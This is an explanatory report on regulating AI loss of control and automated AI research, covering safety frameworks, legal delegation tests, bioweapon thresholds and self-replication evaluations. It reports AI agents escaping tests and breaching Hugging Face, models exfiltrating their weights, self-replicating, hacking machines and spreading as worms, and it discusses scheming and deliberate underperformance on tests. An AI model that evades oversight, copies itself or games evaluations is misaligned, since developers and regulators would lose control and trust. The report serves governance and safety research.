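# Loss of Control and Automated AI Research as Items on a Regulator's List of Hazards

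## The two hazards and the idea of a narrow mandate

Loss of control and automated AI research are two possible dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human control and people cannot readily regain it. Automated AI research means that AI systems do the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. A government that sets up a regulator for the most powerful models has to decide whether the regulator may act on these dangers and which others it may act on, and a common answer is a short list of weapons.

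The short list has a political purpose. Regulators are unelected, and a law that let them act against any AI system they thought dangerous would give them a great deal of power. That power is easier to accept under a narrow mandate, which lets the regulator act only on hazards the legislature has named in advance. The clearest example is a framework put forward in April 2024 by four US senators, the Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, the Democrat Jack Reed and the independent Angus King. Under the text, archived in AGORA as *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), a company planning to train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would notify an oversight body, build in safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats, and obtain a licence before release. The licensing evaluation "would only consider" whether the safeguards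 against those four threats were sufficient, so an examiner who found a different danger in the model would apparently have no ground for refusing the licence. The body would also report to Congress on new risks, so the list could grow, though presumably only if Congress agreed.

The senators chose those four hazards with deliberate misuse in mind. In *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, a release from Senator Jack Reed's office, Romney described the aim as stopping foreign adversaries and "bad actors" from misusing advanced AI to cause widespread harm. The release also cites experts in government, industry and academia who believe AI could one day help people develop such weapons. The government also already employs specialists in these threats, and the framework would have staffed the new body partly with people on loan from the agencies that handle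 them.

Later evidence is consistent with the choice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, reports that several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software.

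Within weeks, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, told the senators that their framework was an excellent first step and asked them to widen it. All four entries concern what people might do with a model. MIRI was also worried about what a model might do by itself, either while a well-intentioned and well-informed person is using it or during training and internal testing, before it has any users.

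### What the terms mean

Definitions of loss of control overlap but set different thresholds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses a similar test, "no clear path to regaining control". The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly established, sets a lower threshold in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). It requires only that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system.

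A real case shows the gap between these wordings. In the summer of 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out many steps without a person directing each one) broke out of tests at the developer OpenAI and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien) calls it the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved third party's systems from start to finish on their own. OpenAI's engineers had noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July, according to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026). When the company wiped a message board that the agents had built to communicate, the agents built another within days of the tests restarting. For some weeks nobody was reliably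 constraining these systems, which seems to meet the UN panel's definition of loss of control. But people did stop them, so control was not lost under the Safety Report's definition.

Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, reviewed 130 works on loss of control and found the definitions too diverse to merge. Its *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) instead proposes a scale with three degrees. A "deviation" does some harm, but less than the economic damage at which US authorities count an event as national. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction. The Hugging Face breach would presumably count as a deviation. A legislator who writes "loss of control" into a statute without specifying the degree could be regulating anything from a minor malfunction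 to human extinction.

Self-exfiltration is narrower. It happens when a model moves its own weights out of its developer's control without permission. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and whoever holds them can run it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes one laboratory study in which researchers presented weights to a model as its own, and the model, given the opportunity, copied code and those weights to new servers.

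Autonomous replication requires more of an AI system, which must copy itself to new computers, pay for them and keep running without human help. For example, an agent could earn money from freelance programming, rent a server with it, install a copy of itself there, and leave the copy to do the same. On the evidence available up to December 2025, one of the steps that models could not reliably complete was passing the identity checks required to rent cloud computers. Replication and self-exfiltration overlap, but either can happen without the other. A model whose weights anyone can download could replicate without having escaped, while a model that escaped to a server nobody was paying for would have exfiltrated itself but would soon stop running.

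Unlike these, automated AI research is already routine. Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that its model Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) explains that "leading" means Claude can complete most of a given task from a high-level instruction, with people still supervising. Scribner's *What "RSI" means* (2026) adds that AI had some part in 90% of the work.

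Recursive self-improvement is the same activity repeated, with each generation of models helping to build the next. Some companies use the phrase for any contribution AI makes to improving models, and others only for AI doing the job with no people involved. The broader kind is years old. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Fortune that developers have long used one generation of models to write code for the systems that produce the next. The narrower kind had not happened by September 2026, and critics whom Scribner cites see the approaching milestone more as automated coding than as an omen. The idea goes back to the British mathematician Irving John Good, who reasoned that the first "ultraintelligent" machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

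### How the hazards connect

Good's proviso connects the two hazards. If machines do the inventing, it matters a great deal whether people still control them, and automated research makes that control harder to maintain in several ways at once.

One is speed. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, points out that the work speeds up as AI takes over more of it, because AI operates much faster than people. Safety testers and regulators do not automatically speed up too. A gain in ability that once took two years, leaving that long to work out how to test for it, might arrive in a few months.

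Automation also removes people who might have noticed a fault while doing the work. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish two easily confused problems. Developers may not understand what they have built, which is a limit of the science. They may also build faster than anyone can check, which the researchers argue is a choice, because developers racing each other don't leave time for checking. The researchers want each laboratory to publish how long it takes to build a system alongside how long it takes to check one.

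An AI system that writes training code, selects data and runs experiments also has access to its successor. Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) describes what could follow if that system is misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with its developer's intentions, and passes the misalignment on. The scenario requires that the developer uses the system for AI research, and that the system is highly capable and disposed to "scheme", or pursue its own goals covertly. All of this could be true without the developer knowing, because a scheming system by definition hides its goals. A system may also pass on misalignment without scheming. Scribner reports a finding that some unwanted traits can pass from one model to another through training data.

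Loss of control and automated AI research can each occur without the other. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems were being tested on their hacking ability, not designing a new model. A company whose AI systems do nine tenths of its research under checks that work has not lost control of them.

### Safety frameworks and the if-then rule

The companies that build these models have already tried to set thresholds for dangerous abilities in safety frameworks, which are published policies that list the dangerous capabilities a developer tracks and describe how it responds to them. Anthropic issued its first in September 2023, and in May 2024 sixteen companies promised to write one. By December 2025 twelve had done so, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

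Most of these documents use an if-then rule. The developer starts from a threat model, a plausible path from an AI system to a catastrophe, and sets a capability threshold at the level of ability a model would need to make that path possible. The developer then tests each new model against the threshold. If the model reaches it or comes close, the developer must have specified safeguards in place: tighter security to protect the weights from theft, and restrictions on use. If the safeguards are not ready, the developer stops. Nine of the twelve policies set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development.

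Biological weapons are the most concrete example of the rule. Anthropic's 2025 policy set one threshold at the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain, and then deploy, a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Evaluators can test for this with an "uplift" trial, which examines how much a model helps novices with the relevant work. OpenAI's framework has two levels, "High", which requires safeguards before a model is released, and "Critical", which requires them during development, even if no one plans to release the model.

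The rule also appeals to regulators because people who disagree about how likely a catastrophe is can still agree on what to do if a model reaches a certain level. But it depends heavily on the test for whether a model has reached that level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) required the company to set out the main risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals, and explain how it had dealt with them, if the model crossed a threshold for automated AI research. In February 2026 the company decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but conceded that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Rather than rely on that judgement alone, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. This was candid and probably sensible, but a regulator who must justify a refusal in court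 would find such a subjective test awkward to use.

Coverage is also uneven. According to the survey's list of the threats in each policy, eleven of the twelve companies addressed biological or chemical weapons, six addressed automated AI research, and four named loss of control, misalignment or autonomous replication.

### Capability, propensity and harm

A threshold can be based on capability, propensity or harm. Capability is what a model can do. Propensity is what it tends to do when it has the ability and the chance, which the *Singapore Consensus* describes as how often, and why, AI systems use abilities that undermine control. Harm is damage that has already occurred. A rule about autonomous replication, for example, could apply once a model can copy itself to a rented server and keep running there, once it does so unprompted in more than a set number of test runs per thousand, or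 once a copy has been found on someone's machine.

To judge whether a model is dangerous in the hands of terrorists seeking weapons, a regulator can largely look only at how much it would help them, because they already intend harm. Loss of control requires the model itself to behave harmfully, as well as to be capable of harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats both as necessary and adds a third condition, an environment that gives the system the access and opportunity to do harm. A pure capability test would give the same score to a model that could replicate itself but never does and to one that tries whenever a test gives it the chance, even though the two pose different problems.

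Even capabilities are harder to measure for loss of control than for misuse. As MIRI explained to the senators, testers of misuse can ask human experts which actions would be most dangerous and then see whether a model, alone or with a non-expert, can carry them out. Testers of autonomy have to establish the full range of what the model can do, and no one has a settled method for eliciting it. Apollo Research judges that a capabilities-first approach is not yet mature enough to support systematic governance of loss of control.

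Harm is the easiest trigger to verify, but it occurs last. It works for hazards that start small and show warning signs, but it is useless for an irreversible loss of control.

Automated AI research fits the scheme awkwardly. Propensity hardly matters, because the developer orders the work and wants it. The capability is commercially valuable and in daily use. Any harm would come later, from what the research produced. A threshold therefore has to mark the point at which a welcome activity becomes hazardous. That point might depend on the pace of progress or on how much checking people still do, and neither is an ability of a single model.

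European guidance allows more than one kind of trigger. Under the code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act, developers should define measurable risk tiers. These tiers must refer to capabilities and may also refer to propensities and risk estimates.

Two questions remain about putting either hazard on a regulator's list. The first is whether a legislator can write it as a threshold that someone outside the company could measure, and the second is whether that threshold would hold up if the company disagreed. ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes national regulators that would prohibit "unauthorised replication, environmental breakout, and autonomous self-improvement". These capabilities could be entries on the list, but someone would still need to work out how to measure them.

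The other question is whether a weapons-focused mandate leaves these hazards out, whether or not its drafters intended it to. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that South Korea's AI Safety Institute counts loss of control as part of its mandate, while its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, concentrates mainly on weapons and cybersecurity. Under the senators' framework, an examiner could have faced a model that was no help to a bomb-maker or a hacker but could design its own successor unsupervised, and none of the four questions on the form would have covered that ability.

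## What a hazard needs before it can go on a regulator's list

The senators' short list raises an old question about when elected politicians may hand power to unelected people. Political theorists and judges have answered it differently, but most want the task to have limits that an outsider can check.

### Why delegated tasks have limits

In *Nonmajoritarian Institutions and the Limits of Democratic Governance* (2001), Giandomenico Majone, a political scientist who studied European regulation, treated delegating power to these institutions largely as a way for politicians to make credible promises. Non-majoritarian institutions are central banks, regulatory agencies and other bodies that use public power without answering directly to voters. A government facing re-election has reason to promise low inflation or strict safety rules and then abandon the promise when it becomes inconvenient.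 The promise is more credible if the decision belongs to a body that doesn't face election. Similarly, a government may sincerely promise to stop any dangerous AI model, then hesitate because the developer employs thousands of its voters and has a rival in China.

Majone thought that only some tasks suit an independent body of experts. Keeping unsafe medicines off the market is one, because it leaves nearly everyone better off, but taking money from one group to give to another is a job for elected politicians. He also argued that an agency could be both independent and accountable if it had a few clear objectives, gave reasons for its decisions and faced review by judges. An agency with many vague objectives can always point to one that it is meeting, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell when it has failed.

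Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, set out similar principles in his book *Unelected Power* (2018). He argues that legislators should insulate an agency from day-to-day politics only if they can specify its goal, society's preferences about that goal are fairly settled, politicians would struggle to stick to the goal themselves, and there is good reason to expect the agency's tools to work. The agency should not make big choices about values or about who gains and loses. Tucker also wants legislators to decide in advance what happens if the agency reaches the limits of its powers in an emergency. Monetary policy fits these principles quite well. A government can set an inflation target of 2%, and anyone can compare it with the published figures.

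Catastrophic AI risk fits them less well. Preferences are partly settled, since hardly anyone wants a company to release a model that helps terrorists make a pathogen. But there is no measure of the regulator's success comparable to the inflation figure. If five years pass without a catastrophe, the regulator may have been excellent, lucky or unnecessary. Outsiders would have to judge it by some earlier sign of danger, and somebody has to choose that sign. Automated AI research is harder still, because deciding whether to slow it down means deciding how to trade safety against wealth and national power. Tucker's principles leave such choices to the legislature, which is a reason to name the hazard in the statute if it is to be regulated at all.

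### How much precision courts require

American courts require much less than Tucker does. Since *J.W. Hampton, Jr. & Co. v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court has let Congress delegate power as long as the statute gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Court has struck down delegations to agencies for lacking such a principle in only two cases, both in 1935. It has upheld instructions to regulate broadcasting in the "public interest, convenience, or necessity" and to set air-quality standards "requisite to protect the public health".

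The test survived a serious challenge in 2025 in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, a case about a fund that subsidises phone and internet services for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Telecommunications companies pay into the fund at a rate that changes every quarter, and the statute sets no numerical cap. The challengers argued that Congress had given away its power to tax. The Court disagreed by six votes to three. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion found enough guidance in the statute, which describes the services and recipients that qualify and lets the Federal Communications Commission raise only what is "sufficient" to support them. The dissenters wanted a stricter rule.

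A statute telling a regulator to prevent loss of control over advanced AI would therefore probably survive this kind of challenge, at least if it also set out a policy and some limits. The regulator would be more vulnerable when it used its power. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. And under *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency that claims authority over a question of vast economic and political significance needs clear permission from Congress. A regulator that blocked a model worth billions of dollars based on a vague phrase could be challenged under both rulings. In the US, careful drafting therefore matters more for helping the regulator win when a developer sues than for establishing that Congress may delegate the power.

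European doctrine is stricter on paper. *Meroni v High Authority* (1958) concerned a scheme for sharing the cost of scrap metal among steelmakers. The High Authority, the executive of the European Coal and Steel Community, had left the scheme to two private-law bodies in Brussels. The Court of Justice held that the High Authority could delegate only "clearly defined executive powers" whose use it could strictly review against objective criteria, and could not give an outside body enough discretion to make economic policy. The Court has since relaxed the doctrine a little. In 2014 it allowed the EU's securities regulator to ban short selling in emergencies, because the legislation set conditions for a ban and judges could review one. The doctrine would apply to a separate European AI agency, but not to the AI Office, which handles the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, because the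 Office is part of the European Commission.

### Five tests for an entry

Together, these demands suggest five tests for a hazard on a regulator's list. This set of tests is the report's own synthesis and has not been proposed by Majone, Tucker or any court.

1. Legislators can define the hazard in words that a court could apply to a disputed case.
2. Officials can observe it before the harm happens.
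3. Officials can attribute it to someone whom the law regulates.
4. Officials can measure it in a way that is hard to game.
5. The law ties it to a duty, so that everyone knows what must happen once a model crosses the line.

A hazard needs a definition because the courts require one. It must be observable early because, as Tucker's principles imply, somebody has to be able to monitor the agency, and after a catastrophe it is too late. It must be attributable because a duty has to fall on someone who could have acted differently. This is harder for AI than for most products, since one company may train a model and publish its weights, and a stranger may then modify it. The hazard must also be hard to game. If developers can get under a threshold whenever crossing it would cost them money, the government's promise has little credibility, which is the problem Majone described. An AI model may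 also game the threshold by deliberately performing badly on a test. Finally, the hazard must trigger a specific duty, because an official who can answer the same finding with either a warning label or a ban is making policy, which the Meroni ruling was meant to prevent.

A drink-driving limit passes all five tests. The law sets an alcohol concentration, a breathalyser can detect it before anyone crashes, the driver is responsible, the reading is hard to fake, and the penalty is known. The limit is also crude, because some people drive badly below it and others drive tolerably above it. Legislators accept this because dangerous driving itself is much harder to measure at the roadside. An AI threshold could be similarly crude and still be useful.

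### How OpenAI chooses what to track

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats an ability as a "tracked category", with thresholds and required safeguards, if the risk it creates meets five conditions. The risk must be plausible, meaning that someone can identify a causal path from the ability to the harm. It must be measurable through evaluations that closely follow the potential for harm. It must be severe, with thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must be net new, in that nobody could have produced the same outcome at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021. It must also be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel the harm at once or can't feasibly prevent it once it is under way.

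These criteria overlap only partly with the five tests above. OpenAI's measurability condition covers much of what the definition and measurement tests cover. Its last condition shows why a warning has to come early, but not that one will. OpenAI's criteria omit attribution, presumably because a company writing rules for its own models already knows who is responsible. Severity and novelty concern whether a hazard belongs on the list, which a legislator would also want to settle before asking whether a regulator could administer the entry.

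OpenAI tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, its term for a model's ability to accelerate AI research. It puts autonomous replication among its "research categories", abilities that might contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria for tracking. Until April 2025, self-improvement and replication belonged to a single category called "model autonomy". OpenAI split it because it judged that self-improvement posed a distinct risk that was plausible, net new and potentially irremediable. The risk was that AI abilities might accelerate rapidly, in a way that was hard to track and had consequences that were hard to predict. OpenAI also used different evaluations for self-improvement. It did not track replication because it judged that the threat models were not mature enough.

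OpenAI's definition of replication suggests why. A model counts only if it can survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit crimes that together amount to severe harm, all without using abilities from the tracked categories. A model that spread by breaking into other people's servers would therefore seem to belong under cybersecurity, and one that made a pathogen would belong under biology. That leaves models that do enormous damage by other means, such as fraud, and it is not obvious how they would do it. Anthropic had reached a similar view in October 2024, when it stopped treating autonomous replication as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards. It had included the trigger partly to have some threshold while it learned more about the threats, but it decided that the abilities it first had in mind did not need the stronger safeguards and should prompt further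 evaluation instead.

The case for tracking self-improvement is less clear-cut than OpenAI's criteria imply. OpenAI calls the risk "hard-to-track", which makes it an awkward fit for a list of measurable risks, and the harm depends on what the faster research produces. But self-improvement is relatively easy to attribute, because the research is run by the developer's own staff on its own computers. The developer can also compare this year's progress with last year's. By contrast, an escaped copy of a model might be running under a false name on a server that nobody has identified.

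OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to the research categories, even though it expects nuclear risks to be substantially more severe. Much of the expertise needed to build a working weapon is classified, so OpenAI cannot fully study whether its models supply it. The company also pointed to physical barriers such as the need for fissile material. One of the senators' four original entries therefore fails a leading developer's test. The senators may still have been right to include it, because whether a hazard can be measured depends partly on who measures it. A government laboratory with security clearances could run tests that OpenAI can't.

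### Anthropic's two lines for biological and chemical weapons

Biological weapons are supposed to be the easy case. Anthropic, for example, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons in version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in July 2026 and was still listed as the latest version in early December (Anthropic, 2026).

The lower threshold concerns existing weapons. It keeps the 2025 policy's test of whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to acquire and use a weapon, but covers only chemical and biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The higher threshold concerns new weapons. A model reaches it if it can "functionally substitute" for the rare expertise that is now the main barrier to developing them. A well-resourced team could then use the model to go from design to deployment without recruiting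 one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need.

Footnotes to the higher threshold clarify several of these terms. The weapon must be able to cause an event at least comparable to COVID-19. The team might have millions of dollars and help from recent PhD graduates of top programmes. A "small number" of specialists means something like hundreds. "Otherwise" refers to a world whose best AI models are those of 2023, so the comparison doesn't shift as ordinary models improve.

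The two thresholds are fairly specific about who is using the model and what they are trying to build, and a drafter could borrow much of this wording. But they don't define how much help is "significant" or how many of a specialist's skills a model must supply before it counts as a substitute, and they don't name a test or a pass mark. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show whether a model has crossed a threshold. It once relied on evaluations chosen in advance, but in 2024 it switched to requiring an argument that the model was far enough from the threshold. Fixed tests could miss new dangers or prove too cautious, and the best tests changed too often for the company's board to approve each one beforehand. These are good reasons for a company to stay flexible, but that flexibility would make it harder for a judge to determine which test a developer had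 failed.

The wording can change, too. On 26 May 2026 Anthropic revised the threshold for new weapons, as a comparison with Anthropic's earlier text shows.

| Element | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Significantly helps to create or obtain the weapon and deploy it | Functionally substitutes for scarce human expertise |
| Who uses it | For example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing | A well-resourced team |
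| Harm the weapon could do | Far beyond that of COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19, or worse |
| Compared with what | Not stated | A world with the best AI models of 2023 |

Anthropic said it revised the threshold to track the threat more closely. Less destructive weapons now count, which makes the threshold easier to reach, but the model has to replace an expert rather than merely help one, which makes it harder. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the new version covers only substitution and excludes other ways a model might contribute. His objection seems right, because a model that doubled the speed of every expert on a team might replace none of them and still bring the weapon much closer to completion.

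### How Anthropic judged Mythos 5

The new wording was soon difficult to apply to Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic makes available only to vetted users. Anthropic offers the same model to the public, with stronger safeguards, as Claude Fable 5. In the system card, the document that accompanies a model's release, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached the lower threshold but acknowledged that it is difficult to be fully confident whether a model has done so.

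The results of the automated tests were mixed. On virology questions that included images, Mythos 5 scored 0.56, against an expert average of 0.221. On two long tasks about designing a way to acquire a pathogen, it scored 0.77 and 0.91, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. In another test, it had to design DNA fragments that would assemble into a virus while evading the screening that DNA suppliers use. It produced viable designs for two of ten pathogens, which was below the lower of Anthropic's two levels of concern. Anthropic gave more weight to the judgements of human experts and to the fact that it had not ruled out that weaker models met the threshold. It would have needed compelling evidence to classify Mythos 5 as safer than those models.

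The strongest evidence for the higher threshold came from a harmless stand-in for weapons work. Six biologists with PhDs each joined an expert in using language models, and each pair had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary engineered strain of the fungus that causes rice blast. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, including two world-leading experts on this fungus or on resistance to it, and the other three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. On this one task, the model seems to have substituted for rare expertise.

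Other evidence suggested limits to Mythos 5's abilities. Five teams of three used the model to plan a catastrophic biological attack, and every plan had critical gaps. Reviewers found that the model rarely produced a truly new idea and sometimes continued with plans after noticing flaws in them. Anthropic also could not check whether the model's biological designs would work in reality. The company concluded that Mythos 5 was near but below the higher threshold, and called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models.

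That verdict is defensible, but it depends on small groups of experts and on how one weighs a striking success in plant biology against failures elsewhere. Another panel might have reached the opposite verdict. The verdict may also depend on the change of wording. Anthropic thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams developing new biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success". This sounds a lot like significant help, so the model might have met the threshold that Anthropic had just replaced, though that threshold also required a weapon far more destructive than COVID-19. Anthropic later concluded that Mythos 5.1 also passed the lower threshold but not the higher one.

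Even so, testing whether a model can help with weapons is easier than testing for loss of control, because experts know which kinds of help matter and evaluators can assume that a terrorist intends harm.

### Safeguards below the line

Anthropic gave Mythos 5 extra protections even though it had judged the model to be below the higher threshold. It added classifiers (automated filters) to Fable 5 to block requests for frontier biological research and pass them to a weaker model. Vetted users with beneficial projects could apply for access to the full abilities. These precautions were sensible given how close the model was to the threshold, and a company can take them whenever it likes. A regulator with a narrow mandate would have more trouble requiring them. If the statute applied the duty only to models that crossed the threshold, and the regulator had found that this one hadn't, the developer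 could refuse to comply.

A threshold also doesn't determine how strict the safeguards should be. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% because the filters were stopping too much legitimate work. Anthropic continued to block areas such as virology and toxicology. The boundary is hard to draw because the same knowledge can be used to treat people or to kill them. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

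Someone also has to check that the safeguards are switched on. A week later, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had left its biological-weapons classifiers off for 11 months in contractors' conversations with its models. An inspector with access to the company's systems might have found this, which a well-drafted threshold would not have revealed.

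Cyber weapons raise similar difficulties. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, and both "many" and "hardened" need interpretation. OpenAI decides whether a model meets the threshold by "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including test scores. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model, had reached this level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had immediately tightened its monitoring of Astra, and acknowledged that it needed an approach extending beyond its current framework. OpenAI did not state that Astra met the threshold until 1 September, after more tests, in *Path to Astra*.

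In both cases the company acted before it was sure. A legislator could make that practice law by applying the duty to any model whose developer cannot rule out a dangerous ability. The developer would then have to produce the evidence, which is fair because it has the model and the test results. But the regulator would still have to decide how much evidence is enough to rule out an ability, and even Anthropic's specialists found that hard for Mythos 5.

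## Testing whether a model can copy itself and survive on its own

Autonomous replication looks easier to test than help with a biological weapon, because a second copy is either running at the end of the test or not, and nobody has to judge whether the model has replaced a rare expert. The result still depends on how hard the task is. At the end of 2024, OpenAI and Google had both given their leading models the lowest risk rating for replication, while researchers in Shanghai reported that a weaker model had copied itself in nine out of ten trials. The two sides had set their models tasks of very different difficulty.

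### The component abilities

Evaluators usually split replication into four abilities. The model must obtain its own weights, acquire computing power (and money, if it plans to pay for it), and get a working copy running on the new machine. The copy must then keep running after payment for the machine comes due or someone tries to remove it.

In an early set of tests in 2023, ARC Evals, now called METR, gave simple agents running on GPT-4 and Claude a dozen tasks related to what it called "autonomous replication and adaptation". The agents completed only the easiest ones.

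In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a larger set called RepliBench, with 20 groups of tasks spread across the four abilities. The tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups. These scores don't show that the model succeeds reliably, because the scoring method gives credit for one success in ten tries. A model that succeeds at a task only one time in fifteen has an even chance of passing.

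Scores have risen quickly on the 11 of the 20 evaluations that AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* follows over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The leading models did best at obtaining computing power and money, and worst at installing a copy and keeping it running. This ranking is a little odd, since real identity checks were still stopping models at the end of 2025. The likely explanation is that AISI's tasks are simplified versions of the real ones. AISI thought models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions.

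### The Fudan experiments

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024), at Fudan University in Shanghai, used a more direct test in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They told agents to "replicate yourself as a running instance on the local device" and gave them no further help. An agent running on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in nine of ten trials, and one running on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B succeeded in five. Neither model refused in any trial. In one failed trial, the agent identified a possible conflict between two programs and shut down the process running its own model.

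The group then tested 32 systems, ten times each, and reported that 11 could replicate themselves (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*). The smallest of the 11 had 14 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights, whose count is a rough measure of its size) and could run on a personal computer. Success rose with size, from 10% of trials at 14 billion parameters to 70% at 123 billion.

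The obvious objection is that copying local files is much easier than surviving in the world. In the 2024 trials, the agent started in the folder that held its own code and weights, on a machine powerful enough to run a second copy. It did not have to pay for computing or avoid detection. The 2025 definition of success likewise required a running copy on a device that the system "has access to". These trials mostly tested installation, which is closer to setting up software than to escaping. The researchers made some trials harder, for instance by leaving out software that the copy would need, but even then the agent faced neither problem.

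OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested their models on separate sub-tasks and reported that the models could do few of the important ones. The Fudan group had its own fair complaint that the companies hadn't described the software around the models in enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests. The group also had a good reason for using models whose weights anyone can download. An agent that depends on OpenAI's servers can copy its own code, but every copy will stop when OpenAI turns the servers off.

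*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* compared RepliBench with the Fudan work, found that their results conflicted, and rated the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative". That rating was reasonable for the systems it covered, which date from mid-2025 or earlier. But the two programmes measured different things, so their results conflict less than the rating suggests, and newer experiments have since tested much more of the replication sequence in one go.

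### Whole runs in 2026

Air and colleagues at the safety group Palisade Research published a test of self-replication in May 2026. An agent had to break into a second machine and leave a working model there. Results improved sharply from one generation of models to the next.

| Model | Released | Success, leaving out refusals | Success, counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% | 6% |
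| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Not stated | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Not stated | 33% | 27% |

The researchers had the Claude and GPT models install a Qwen model rather than copy themselves, because their own weights sit on company servers. The 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 therefore measures how well it can spread a model it has been handed, and doesn't show whether it could get its own weights out of Anthropic. The Qwen models copied their own weights. In a separate demonstration, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on a machine in Canada. Copies then set up further copies in the United States, Finland and India in under three hours, with no human help.

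Each target machine had one deliberate weakness and no defences. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared such environments to "soft jelly" and expected far less scary results on a company network with even moderate monitoring. Another expert, quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, pointed out that a large model is far bigger than a computer virus. Copying one means moving hundreds of gigabytes, which somebody would probably notice. This objection is strong for the biggest models but weaker for one the size of Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on a single processor.

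The next two studies also examined smaller models. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer, and had a freely downloadable model from 2025 direct it. They released it 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines and let it run for a week each time. On average it spread to 62% of the network, and copies made copies for up to seven generations. Once again, every machine had at least one planted weakness, and none had antivirus software or an active firewall.

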